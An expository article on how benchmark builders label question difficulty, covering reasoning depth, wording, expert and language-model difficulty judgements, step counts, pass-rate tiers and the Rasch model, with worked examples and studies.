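# How benchmark questions are labelled easy, medium or hard: reasoning, wording and human checks

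## What it means for a question to be hard

People who build benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, often label each question easy, medium or hard and score models separately on each group. Someone who learns that a model scores 90 percent on the easy questions and 40 percent on the hard ones will probably draw a conclusion about the limits of its reasoning, and that conclusion is reliable only if the labels are accurate. Educational testers faced the same problem long before language models existed, and many of the useful concepts come from them.

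An *item* is one question or task together with its answer key. The *assigned label* is the builder's rating of the item as easy, medium or hard, and a *tier* is all the items with the same assigned label. A *panel* is the set of people or models whose answers show how hard an item is in practice. The *construct* is the ability the builder set out to measure.

Now take two invented items:

> Ana, Ben and Cara are siblings. Ana is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cara. Which of the three is the youngest?

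> Cara, whom Ben, whom Ana antedates in nativity, likewise antedates, is their sibling. Which of the three is puisne to the other two?

Both items are 23 words long and require the same inference: Ana is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cara, so Cara is the youngest. But the second item uses "puisne", an old legal word for younger, so most readers would need longer to answer it, and more of them would get it wrong. A benchmark builder who defines difficulty by how people perform would label the second item hard, but one who defines it by how much reasoning a question takes would not.

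### Complexity and difficulty

*Complexity and Difficulty of Items in Learning Systems*, by Pelánek, Effenberger and Čechák, separates these two senses by the data each measure uses. A complexity measure uses only the item's text and solution. Examples are the length of the text, the count of numbers in it and the number of steps in the solution, all of which a builder can compute before anyone has answered. An item's *measured difficulty* is calculated only from records of performance, where the item appears as just an identification number. The basic difficulty measures are the error rate (the share of the panel that gets the item wrong) and the median response time.

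*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) gives a reason to separate complexity from difficulty. In psychological research on how people learn to steer simulated systems, researchers often took whatever feature went with low scores and called it a source of complexity. Complexity identified this way cannot explain the low scores, because the scores were used to identify it. Beckmann and Goode instead place complexity in the task and its circumstances, and difficulty in the person. *Beyond Psychometrics* (Beckmann, Birney and Goode, 2017) similarly defines complexity as the demand and difficulty as the degree of success in meeting it. With this distinction, a benchmark builder can compare an item's complexity with how well people do on it. If they do much better than its complexity would suggest, they may have found a route to the answer that the builder never planned.

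A question can look harder than it is. The product 37 × 418 × 96 × 251 × 0 looks demanding if you count its operations or digits, but anyone who notices the zero can answer it immediately. Pelánek and colleagues describe a similar case from programming lessons, where an item can contain advanced concepts and still have an answer that students guess from its layout.

The opposite case is famous. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball; how much is the ball? The words are plain and the algebra is short, but 10 cents comes to mind at once and it is wrong. The answer is 5 cents. This is one of three items in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced. Across 3,428 people in 35 studies he found a mean of 1.24 correct answers out of three, and only 17 percent got all three, according to *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection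 Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*

How hard a question is depends on who answers it as well as on the question itself. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* reports that most mathematically trained groups were very likely to solve the bat-and-ball item, while errors were more common among the least trained. The same applies to models. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines an item's difficulty for a given model as how much of its written reasoning, counted from the start, the model needs before it can answer correctly, and stresses that this is not a property of the item alone.

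How hard a question appears also depends on what the people answering it have done beforehand. Pelánek and colleagues compare two Python exercises with nearly equal median solving times, 144 and 140 seconds. The second arguably requires much more knowledge, but most students met the first at the very start, while most who reached the second had already seen at least 17 other problems. Researchers use statistical models, the simplest of which is the Rasch model, to try to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the people answering it.

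Complexity measures also depend partly on people. A benchmark builder counting the concepts in an arithmetic item has to decide whether addition and subtraction are one concept or two, and they are probably two for a seven-year-old and one for an engineer. The distinction between complexity and difficulty is therefore a practical one, and Pelánek and colleagues present it as such.

### Reasoning depth

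*Reasoning depth* is the number of dependent inferences needed to get from the information in a question to its answer. Both "dependent" and "needed" need careful interpretation.

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) define a question's depth by drawing the route to its answer as a graph. Each node is a lookup or an inference, and each arrow shows that one result is used to produce another. Depth is the number of nodes on the longest path to the answer. In their example, "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?", a solver can look up the two release years independently, so both lookups are at depth one and the comparison is at depth two. Adding more films would add lookups but not depth, unless the comparison were split into successive steps. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) also counts the minimum number of inference steps, and uses a separate measure,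 reasoning width, for how much ambiguity a solver has to handle.

"Needed" is harder to define. Programs that generate logic problems usually start from a proof of, say, five steps, print its premises as the problem and record a depth of five. Those five steps are enough to solve the problem, but some may be avoidable, as the four multiplications above are. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) therefore computed which steps occur in every possible proof. In ProofWriter, a collection of such problems in simple English, problems with a stated depth of five had an average of 4.7 unavoidable steps. In another collection, FLD×2, they had only about two.

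Even that count depends on what counts as a step. Juran and colleagues use the chain "a; if a then b; if b then c" and so on up to f. If a solver may only apply one conditional at a time, all five steps are unavoidable. If the solver may also merge two conditionals into one before using them, there are 42 minimal proofs of f, and no step is common to all of them. Each proof still has five steps, so a question with no unavoidable step is not necessarily easy. A depth figure therefore needs to come with a list of the permitted rules. Ordinary prose has no such list, so depth counts can differ. When Qin and colleagues had two language models draw the reasoning graphs for 6,550 questions, the models agreed on the depth in only 65.6 percent of cases.

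A question that needs more reasoning steps can be harder, but how much harder depends on the model. On problems that Juran and colleagues built so that every step was unavoidable, the model gpt-oss-120b fell from 89 percent correct at one to three steps to 10 percent at thirteen or more, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors at any number of steps. Some researchers would equate the number of steps with difficulty. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) calls the correspondence between the two "the core definition of cognitive complexity", because people already regard a problem with more intermediate steps as harder.

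How much difficulty a step adds also depends on the task. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models from around early 2025 three kinds of task and, within each kind, varied only the number of steps, from 5 to 50. At five steps, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 98 percent right when tracking the values of seven variables, but 35 percent when updating a web of alliances and rivalries. For puzzles solved by people, Pelánek and colleagues report that solution length correlates with median solving time at 0.77 in Rush Hour, a game of sliding cars out of the way, but at 0.19 in the crate-pushing game Sokoban. Counting the kinds of reasoning instead of the steps didn't help in *ASP-Bench* (2026), where that count had no significant correlation with how many attempts at running code an AI agent needed.

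Depth, then, is a complexity measure. It may predict measured difficulty well or badly, and a builder has to check which.

### Linguistic complexity and other sources of difficulty

*Linguistic complexity* is the load that an item's grammar, vocabulary and length put on the reader. Pelánek and colleagues list many ways to measure it, from the length and rarity of words to the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and the number of words before the main verb. The best-known formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level,

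grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59,

which gives an American school grade. For the plain item about Ana, Ben and Cara it comes to about 2.6, for the tangled one about 7.4. The direction is right, but the formula misses most of what makes the second item unpleasant. "Puisne" has two syllables, the same as "older", so its rarity costs nothing. The nesting of one clause inside another costs nothing either, beyond making the sentence longer. Counting words before the main verb catches the nesting better: there are ten in the tangled opening sentence and never more than four in the plain item.

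The count for reasoning depth starts from what the item states, after the reader has understood the sentences. Untangling nested clauses may well be a kind of reasoning too, but the count excludes it either way.

Wording can make a question much harder even when it requires the same inferences. Pelánek and colleagues cite a study of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which some disguised versions, identical in structure, were 16 times harder than others. Language models have been tested on Blocksworld, a set of planning tasks about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same tasks under different names. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two match in structure, and cite results in which older models scored up to 62.6 percent on Blocksworld but under 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. That gap has since narrowed a lot. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art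 Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks in their standard form and none with obscured names, while GPT-5 solved 205 in standard form and 152 with obscured names. How much difficulty the wording adds therefore depends partly on the panel.

A question can also be hard because of the knowledge it requires. "What is the capital city of Angola?" has the same grammar as the question about France, but more people will get it wrong. Some required knowledge is so obvious that nobody writes it down. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, discuss the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big". To work out what was too big, a reader has to know that a container must be larger than its contents. People hardly notice this step, but Storks and colleagues considered this kind of problem unsolved for machines at the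 time. Knowledge can also make an item too easy. *JustLogic* (2025) tests for this by deleting the premises of a reasoning item and leaving the question and its answer options. If a model still does clearly better than chance, it can answer using what it already knew.

The more the wrong options in a multiple-choice item resemble the right one, the more carefully a solver has to think. In data from Pelánek and colleagues, Czech pupils could spell "stop" but often picked "stand" by mistake, because the Czech translations sound alike.

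Longer questions are usually harder. Within the tasks that Qin and colleagues collected, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of text length was associated with a drop of about 1.7 percentage points in predicted score, and the same move in reasoning depth with a drop of 1.6. But a hint or a half-finished solution makes a question both longer and easier. A question can also look hard because it is faulty, with a wrong answer key or several defensible answers. If the key is wrong, every competent solver can be marked wrong on even the easiest question in a benchmark, and the error rate alone isn't enough to tell a faulty question from a hard one.

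### Difficulty that the test was not meant to have

The standard answer to which of these sources should count toward a label comes from Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity is a property of the meaning people give a test's scores, not of the test itself. One threat to validity is *construct-irrelevant difficulty*, where something unrelated to what the test is meant to measure makes it harder for some test-takers. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers and people with limited English get scores that understate their knowledge. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when a clue in the format gives the answer away or a reader already knows the passage.

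In *PARSE*, Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt (2026) rejected "hard" items whose difficulty came from convoluted grammar or obscure vocabulary. To apply such a rule, a builder must first define what the benchmark measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. They advise measuring only the intended ability. For example, they note that about a fifth of the benchmarks require an output format that can itself be a challenge.

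Messick called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He wrote that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. The answer also depends on the test's purpose. If an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that involves a lot of reading, a reading load in the test is not a flaw.

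Labelling the tangled item about Cara "hard" would mislead in a mathematics test, where the skill is putting quantities in order and the nested clauses are construct-irrelevant. The label is fair in a test of English grammar, because the nested clauses are what the examiner wants to measure. In that test, the examiner should keep the ordering of ages trivial, so that nobody who has parsed the sentence fails for another reason.

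Whether confusing wording should count toward the difficulty of a question in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues say it is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, in which case confusing wording only interferes. But a builder who wanted to know whether a model can handle problems as people actually write them would have reason to keep some of that wording and count it toward the difficulty label.

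## Labels set before anyone answers: judgement and counting steps

Benchmark builders usually have to label a question's difficulty before anyone has answered it. They can ask someone to judge how hard it looks, or they can count something in it, most often the steps in its solution. Either way, the label is a prediction that later answers can show to be wrong.

### Labels from contests and experts

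MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions, gives each problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* and set the levels "following AoPS", or Art of Problem Solving, an American company that prepares high-school students for such competitions. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest get a 1 and the hardest get a 5. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for students who did well in an earlier round, are level 5. Later papers often leave out where the levels came from. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), for example, states only that the problems "are classified" by difficulty.

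Going by those examples, contest organisers had already done much of the judging when they decided which exam a problem belonged in and how early it should come. This makes the levels rather coarse. Taken literally, the AIME rule gives a 5 to all fifteen problems on an exam, even though the organisers arrange them roughly from easy to hard. The levels are also set separately for each subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may well be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares competitions using a ten-point AoPS scale that rates whole contests. For single olympiad problems, it uses a separate list by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

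Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who got between 8 and 18 right. Hendrycks and colleagues offered these results only as a rough human comparison, and about four problems per level is too few to check whether the levels match what people find hard. Language models in 2021 got at most 15 percent on level 1 and under 7 percent overall. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARK* that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 82.4 percent on a selection of 500 problems. Some evaluators now test models only on the top level. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, for example, consists of the 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set.

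LingOly, a benchmark of puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, also takes its labels from a contest. Its levels are Breakthrough, Foundation, Intermediate, Advanced and Round 2. The same puzzle can appear at two levels, and *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes one with a difficulty score of 41 percent at Breakthrough and 45 percent at Foundation. Presumably different contestants sat it at each level. The task is the same for a model under both labels, so the label partly describes the intended contestants. The levels also differ in topic. The two lowest have no puzzles about compounding, the joining of words into new words. A model that was bad at compounding would therefore lose marks for it only at the higher levels, and its scores would look like a general weakness on harder puzzles.

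GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65 percent, while skilled people from outside it got 34 percent after searching the web for more than half an hour on average. Guessing gives 25 percent. The widely used "Diamond" subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so it is based on people's answers rather than on opinions of how hard a question looks. Requiring two correct experts is a sensible protection against wrong answer keys, but it also excludes sound questions that experts get wrong too, even though people often describe Diamond as the hardest part of GPQA. Specialist training makes a large difference on the Diamond questions,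 but the selection doesn't show how much of that difference is reasoning and how much is knowledge.

In other cases, whoever writes the question also labels it. Examiners in Korea attach point values to exam questions, and Mozafari and colleagues specified the difficulty in the prompt they used to generate PARSE's questions.

### Putting items in order and getting the level right

Educational testers have studied judgements of difficulty closely because pass marks can depend on them. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* describes the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would score on each item. Testers add up each expert's estimates to get a proposed pass mark, then average the proposals across experts. If an expert gives such a candidate a 90 percent chance of answering one question correctly, 60 percent for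 a second and 30 percent for a third, the expert's proposed pass mark is 1.8 out of 3.

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested how well teachers, who should be good judges, can estimate item difficulty. Twenty-six sixth-grade teachers estimated how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test. They were more accurate about the students as a whole than about the borderline students, but not highly accurate about either. Most benchmark builders know far less about the people or models that will answer their questions than a teacher knows about a class.

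A year earlier Impara and Plake had reported that teachers could rank items by difficulty very well but misjudged how many students would get them right. Someone can have either skill without the other. Suppose 80, 60 and 40 percent of students get three items right. One judge guesses 95, 85 and 75 percent. The order is perfect, but if the builder calls anything above 70 percent easy, all three items get the label "easy". A second judge guesses 60 percent for all three, so the guesses don't rank the items at all. But this judge's root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, is smaller, at 16 points compared with 26 for the first.

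A benchmark builder who only wants to present questions from easiest to hardest needs a judge who can rank them correctly. To apply a label like "hard", the judge must also estimate how difficult each question is.

### Language models as judges

One reason to use a language model to judge difficulty is that it can read thousands of items in the time a teacher needs for fifty. Three studies from 2026 compared models' judgements with the difficulty of items in real exams.

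Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, gave ten models 1,031 multiple-choice questions from the ENEM, an exam that millions of Brazilian students take each year. The agency that runs the exam publishes a difficulty value for each question, estimated from students' answers, and the researchers converted these values to a scale from 1 to 10. The models read the questions in English translation, with charts and pictures turned into text, and estimated each question's difficulty as a whole number on the same scale. The researchers tried up to eight ways of phrasing the request.

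Even with the phrasing that worked best overall for each model, the rank correlation between its ratings and the official values was only 0.10 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. The root-mean-square error was between 1.40 and 2.25 points. Always answering with the average difficulty gives an error of 1.19, which is lower than any model's. Llama 3.2 3B had the smallest error of the models but also the lowest rank correlation. Its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, much like those of the second judge above.

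All ten models rated the questions too easy, o3 by about three points, GPT-4o by about 1.8 and the rest by around one. A builder who has measured the difficulty of a sample of items can easily correct for this by adding the same amount to all of a model's ratings, but that won't fix mistakes in how the model ordered the questions. For example, students found mathematics questions with visuals easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about the same. The models had only text descriptions of the visuals, so they might judge the originals differently.

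Newer models rank items by difficulty somewhat better. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 models rate questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants, on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, with 100 for the hardest. Claude Opus 5 had the best rank correlations, 0.44 on 201 USMLE items and 0.49 on 158 PANCE items. The winning system in a 2024 competition on the same USMLE data had reached about 0.25. Even so, given two items at random, a judge with correlations of this size would correctly pick the harder one only about two times in three.

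As in Brazil, the percentiles were too low. They should average about 50, but GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE, and it put no PANCE item above 58. Xiong and colleagues tried to correct this with a rubric. They showed Opus 5 several hundred other items with their measured difficulty, and had it describe what the items in each of five difficulty bands had in common. They then gave this description to all 12 models.

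Xiong and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how often a model chose the right band. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large misses more than small ones. With the rubric, Opus 5's kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on the USMLE and from 0.16 to 0.25 on the PANCE. But its rank correlations fell very slightly, and those of the other four commercial models fell further. The researchers suggest that the rubric mainly got the models to use more of the scale, which would move more items into the right broad band without making the models better at telling which of two items is harder.

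*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models label items easy, medium or hard. The study used 1,443 reading and writing items from a college admission test, split fairly evenly between the three levels, and tested the models on 217 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the best result from simply asking a model for the label, with 61.8 percent of items labelled correctly and a kappa of 0.58. GPT-5, a stronger model, labelled 39.2 percent correctly, compared with about 35 percent for calling every item easy. The table gives the percentage of items at each level that the two models labelled easy, medium and hard.

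| Test's own label | GPT-4.1: easy | medium | hard | GPT-5: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 44 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 7 | 85 | 8 | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| Hard | 5 | 52 | 43 | 57 | 43 | 0 |

GPT-5 labelled no items hard, so a benchmark that relied on its labels would have no hard tier. Its labels still partly matched the order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.46, because more than three quarters of the items it labelled medium were hard and none were easy.

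More reasoning made GPT-5's labels worse, with kappa falling from 0.41 at its lowest reasoning setting to about 0.2 at the medium and high settings. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers nearly every question easily fails to identify which ones students find hard. A separate test on 1,338 items fits that explanation, since telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43. However, the same instruction barely helped most of the other models.

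ConvBERT, a much smaller and older language model, did slightly better than GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.63. Wang and colleagues had trained it on about a thousand items whose levels they already knew. Someone building a new benchmark may have no such items. A builder who has only a general-purpose model would do better to use its ordering of the items than its labels. Sorting the items by rating and calling the top third hard at least produces a hard tier, although with rank correlations below 0.5 many items will end up in the wrong third.

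### Counting the steps

Counting looks more objective, because two people who follow the same rule should arrive at the same number. Take this question:

> In which country was the director of the film *Parasite* born?

A solver has to find out that Bong Joon-ho directed the film, that he was born in Daegu, and that Daegu is in South Korea. Each step uses the result of the one before, so the reasoning depth is three. Researchers call questions like this *multi-hop*, because the solver hops from one fact to the next.

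To turn a count of three steps into a label, the builder has to set boundaries between the levels. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* suggests groups of one to three, four to six, and seven or more steps, which would put the question in the easiest group. IndiaFinBench, a benchmark on Indian financial regulation, reserves "easy" for questions with a single step, so the question would be at least medium. The count can also change with the source. If an article about Bong gives his birthplace as "Daegu, South Korea", the question takes only two steps.

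Someone also has to do the counting. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* would have a capable model write out its solution in numbered steps, and use the number of steps as the difficulty. Since some models are wordier than others, it offers an adjusted version,

adjusted depth = steps ÷ log(1 + length of the solution in tokens),

where a token is a word or part of a word. Three steps in 60 tokens come to 0.73 (with natural logarithms), and the same three steps padded out to 600 tokens come to 0.47. So padding a step lowers the score of a problem that hasn't changed. Splitting steps has a larger effect in the other direction. A model that breaks each of the three steps into two, and uses 120 tokens, gives the problem a score of 1.25. The adjustment therefore does little about the more serious risk, that two models divide the same reasoning differently.

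*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, a proposal that reports no experiments, deals with overlong solutions by treating a solution as proper only if every step is necessary. But Juran and colleagues found that, in logic problems, which steps are necessary depends on the rules a solver may use. The proposal accepts that knowledge and language also make questions harder, but treats them as secondary.

### Shortcuts

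A solver can skip steps that the builder counted. Asked which country the director of *Parasite* was born in, someone who knows only that the film is South Korean can guess South Korea and be right. The same question about *Titanic* also has three steps, leading to James Cameron, to Kapuskasing in Ontario and to Canada, but guessing the film's country gives the United States, which is wrong. By step count the two questions are equally hard, but a benchmark full of questions like the first would overstate how well a model combines facts.

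In 2019 Min and colleagues, and separately Chen and Durrett, found that solvers could answer many of the questions in HotpotQA, a well-known set of multi-hop questions, without combining the facts they were meant to require.

*PerceptionComp* (2026) describes one way to guard against this. The benchmark has 1,114 questions about 279 videos, and each question combines several conditions. One question asks which floor a person last appeared on before dropping their apartment keys, not their office keys. The solver has to tell the two sets of keys apart, find the moment when the right set falls, go back to the person's previous appearance and work out the floor. Here the conditions form a chain, so an early mistake makes the later steps wrong. In other questions, all the conditions describe the same target, such as an object's colour, its location and the time it appears. The annotators checked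 that the answer was unique and that no smaller set of conditions was enough to identify it. A second annotator repeated the check, and the annotators revised or dropped questions that failed.

The check ensures that a solver needs all of a question's conditions to be certain of the answer. A solver who uses only two out of three conditions may still narrow down the five answer options enough to make a good guess. The annotators made guessing harder by taking all five options from the same category, such as colours.

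The difficulty levels in PerceptionComp, from 1 to 3, combine counting with judgement. Experts considered both the number of conditions and how hard each one was, so a question with two very hard conditions could get a higher level than one with three easy ones. This avoids treating every step as equal, but it relies on human judgement again, with the weaknesses that Impara and Plake found. In a human study, people who could watch each video only once got 19 percent right, about the same as guessing, while experts with unlimited time and rewatching could get everything right. These figures are good evidence that the benchmark as a whole requires repeated viewing, but they cover all three levels together, so they don't show whether level 3 is harder than level 2.

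### Puzzles with a difficulty setting

If a program writes the questions, the builder can choose the difficulty in advance. Zhang and colleagues generated the 4,500 puzzles in FRONTIER-4.5K this way. A third of the puzzles ask the solver to apply a series of transformations to symbols, a third to follow chains of logical rules, and a third to answer questions about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. Each puzzle has a difficulty between 0 and 1, computed from the settings that produced it. For the logic puzzles, these are the length of the rule chain and the number of irrelevant facts. For the graph puzzles, they are the size of the graph, how densely connected it is, and how complex the question is. Because the difficulty comes from the settings and a conventional program works out the answers, the builder needs no human or model to judge the difficulty or write the answer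 key.

Because the scale is continuous, Zhang and colleagues could plot a model's accuracy against difficulty and look for the point where accuracy drops to 50 percent, which they call the model's capability boundary. They scaled difficulty separately for each kind of puzzle, so the boundary is meaningful only within one kind. Qwen3-8B solved 88.8 percent of the symbol puzzles, 76.4 percent of the logic puzzles and 20.1 percent of the graph puzzles, so a graph puzzle rated 0.5 is unlikely to be about as hard for it as a symbol puzzle rated 0.5.

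Changing a setting can also change something the builder didn't intend. A larger graph takes more text to describe, so the harder graph puzzles are longer. Zhang and colleagues added small random disturbances to a model's input and measured how strongly its internal state reacted. The reaction weakened as the graph puzzles got harder, but largely because the text got longer. They had to estimate and subtract the effect of length before they could draw any conclusions about reasoning. Similarly, if accuracy falls as such puzzles get harder, the drop may partly reflect trouble with long inputs.

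Some settings meant to make a puzzle harder may make it easier. In one kind of graph puzzle, the solver must decide whether a path connects two points, and denser graphs count as harder. But adding connections to a random graph makes a path more likely, so unless the program balances the yes and no answers, a solver who always said yes would do better on the denser graphs.

### When more steps don't mean more errors

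A question can also be hard with very few steps. In one PANCE item, a woman wants a copper contraceptive coil, and the candidate has to say which of several conditions in her medical history rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. Candidates who know this need only one step, but others can hardly work it out from the question, and the other conditions listed look like more familiar warning signs. When Opus 5 compared pairs of PANCE items with known difficulty, it wrote in its rubric that the apparent number of reasoning steps should not decide which item is harder. Its USMLE rubrics gave more weight to reasoning, and the harder USMLE items more often required a candidate to combine several findings, such as a drug and a trend in laboratory results. So in Xiong and colleagues' study, the value of counting steps seems to differ even between two medical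 exams.

Step counts may work better when combined with other information, at least in mathematics. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yi and colleagues sorted 263 college entrance mathematics items into three difficulty levels with 80.6 percent accuracy. Their program used eight features, including the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the calculations and the knowledge required, and learned how to combine them from items of known difficulty. The collection was small, however, and Wang and colleagues got no higher than 63 percent with any method on their reading and writing items. Mathematics problems may suit this approach better because their solutions divide more naturally into steps.

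IndiaFinBench labels questions by step count alone. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, built it from 406 questions about texts by India's securities regulator and central bank. The 160 easy questions require extracting one fact from the text, the 182 medium ones involve several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones involve several regulatory documents or complex arithmetic. If the labels worked, accuracy should fall from easy to medium and again from medium to hard. It did so for only three of the 12 models Pall tested, the first three in this table.

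| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| Average of all 12 models | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.1 |

On average, the models in the table did equally well at all three levels. There are only 64 hard questions, so chance alone can easily move a model's score on them by five points. The exact pattern for any one model therefore means little, and the average could hide a small real decline, though it is unlikely to hide a large one. Even the steepest fall, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, may not reflect difficulty with reasoning. Pall attributes it to the scoring rule, which compares answers with the key quite literally and can reject a correct answer because of its format.

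According to Pall, the labels failed because the hard questions usually state which rule amends which, so a model that can keep track of a long text only has to follow the chain of amendments. The medium questions more often depend on one qualifying clause, which adds little to the step count but is easy to miss.

The mix of tasks may also have contributed. One of IndiaFinBench's four question types asks whether two passages from different regulatory documents contradict each other. Using more than one document counts towards a "hard" label under Pall's definition. But the correct answer is "no" for 53 of these 62 questions, and the models averaged 91.5 percent on this type, compared with 67.2 percent on numerical questions. If many of these questions are in the hard tier, they will have raised its scores.

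## Labels computed from answers and solving times

Pall had models answer IndiaFinBench's questions and discovered that its labels didn't work. A benchmark builder can also collect answers from a panel first and compute the labels from them. The simplest way is to calculate each question's error rate, or its pass rate (the share of the panel that gets it right), and choose cut-offs between easy, medium and hard.

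*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) labelled 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the regions of France by the share of 32 models that answered each one correctly. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 1 to 30 billion parameters. A question is easy if at least 80 percent of the models get it right, medium from 40 to 80 percent and hard from 10 to 40 percent. Human reviewers rechecked the questions below 10 percent and kept most of them as hard. The final set has 808 easy, 1,387 medium and 937 hard questions.

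With 32 models, a question is easy if at least 26 answer it correctly and medium if 13 to 25 do, so one model's answer can change its label. Some of those answers are close to random. CroissantLLM Chat, a small French model, correctly answered 25 percent of the easy questions and 17 percent of the hard ones, but its answers count as much as the best model's.

Guessing also affects what "hard" means. Each question has five options, one of which is "I don't know" and counts as wrong. A model that picks at random is right 20 percent of the time, or 25 percent if it never picks "I don't know". A question that no model knows the answer to will therefore usually be labelled hard, along with questions that a third of the panel can answer without guessing.

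CARTE's labels depend heavily on the panel, so "hard" means hard for a fairly small model that has to answer immediately. The panel's best model got 37.2 percent of the hard questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not on the panel, got 88.8 percent. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GLM-5.3, from a different company, still got 68.5 percent. The outside models also wrote their answers, whereas Almeida Carneiro and colleagues took each panel model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, without letting it write anything.

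GLM-5.3, which was not used to set the tiers, scores 99.5 percent on easy questions, 92.2 percent on medium and 68.5 percent on hard, so the tiers are in the right order for this model. The same pattern among the 32 panel models would be much weaker evidence of the order, because their mistakes were used to define the tiers.

### The Rasch model

A pass rate mixes up how difficult an item is with how able the panel is. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two by giving each respondent one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty:

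P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance is 73 percent if ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and 88 percent if it exceeds difficulty by 2.

To find these numbers, the builder makes a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and enters 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A computer can then fit abilities and difficulties together:

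1. Start every ability and difficulty at 0.
2. Use the formula to predict the chance of a right answer in each cell, and add up the chances for each respondent and each item.
3. Raise the ability of any respondent who got more items right than predicted, and lower it for any who got fewer. Raise the difficulty of any item that fewer respondents got right than predicted, and lower it for any that more got right.
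4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted totals match the real ones.

Most software uses faster methods based on the same principle. If everyone gets an item right, step 3 lowers its estimated difficulty forever, so many programs also include a starting assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

Now take an item of difficulty 1 and give it to two panels of three models each.

| Panel | Abilities | Chance of a right answer | Average | Label with CARTE's cut-offs |
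|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | −1, 0, 1 | 12%, 27%, 50% | 30% | Hard |
| Stronger | 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 73%, 88% | 70% | Medium |

The same item gets a different label from each panel. With enough answers, the Rasch model can recover its difficulty of 1 from either panel, as long as both panels are measured on the same scale.

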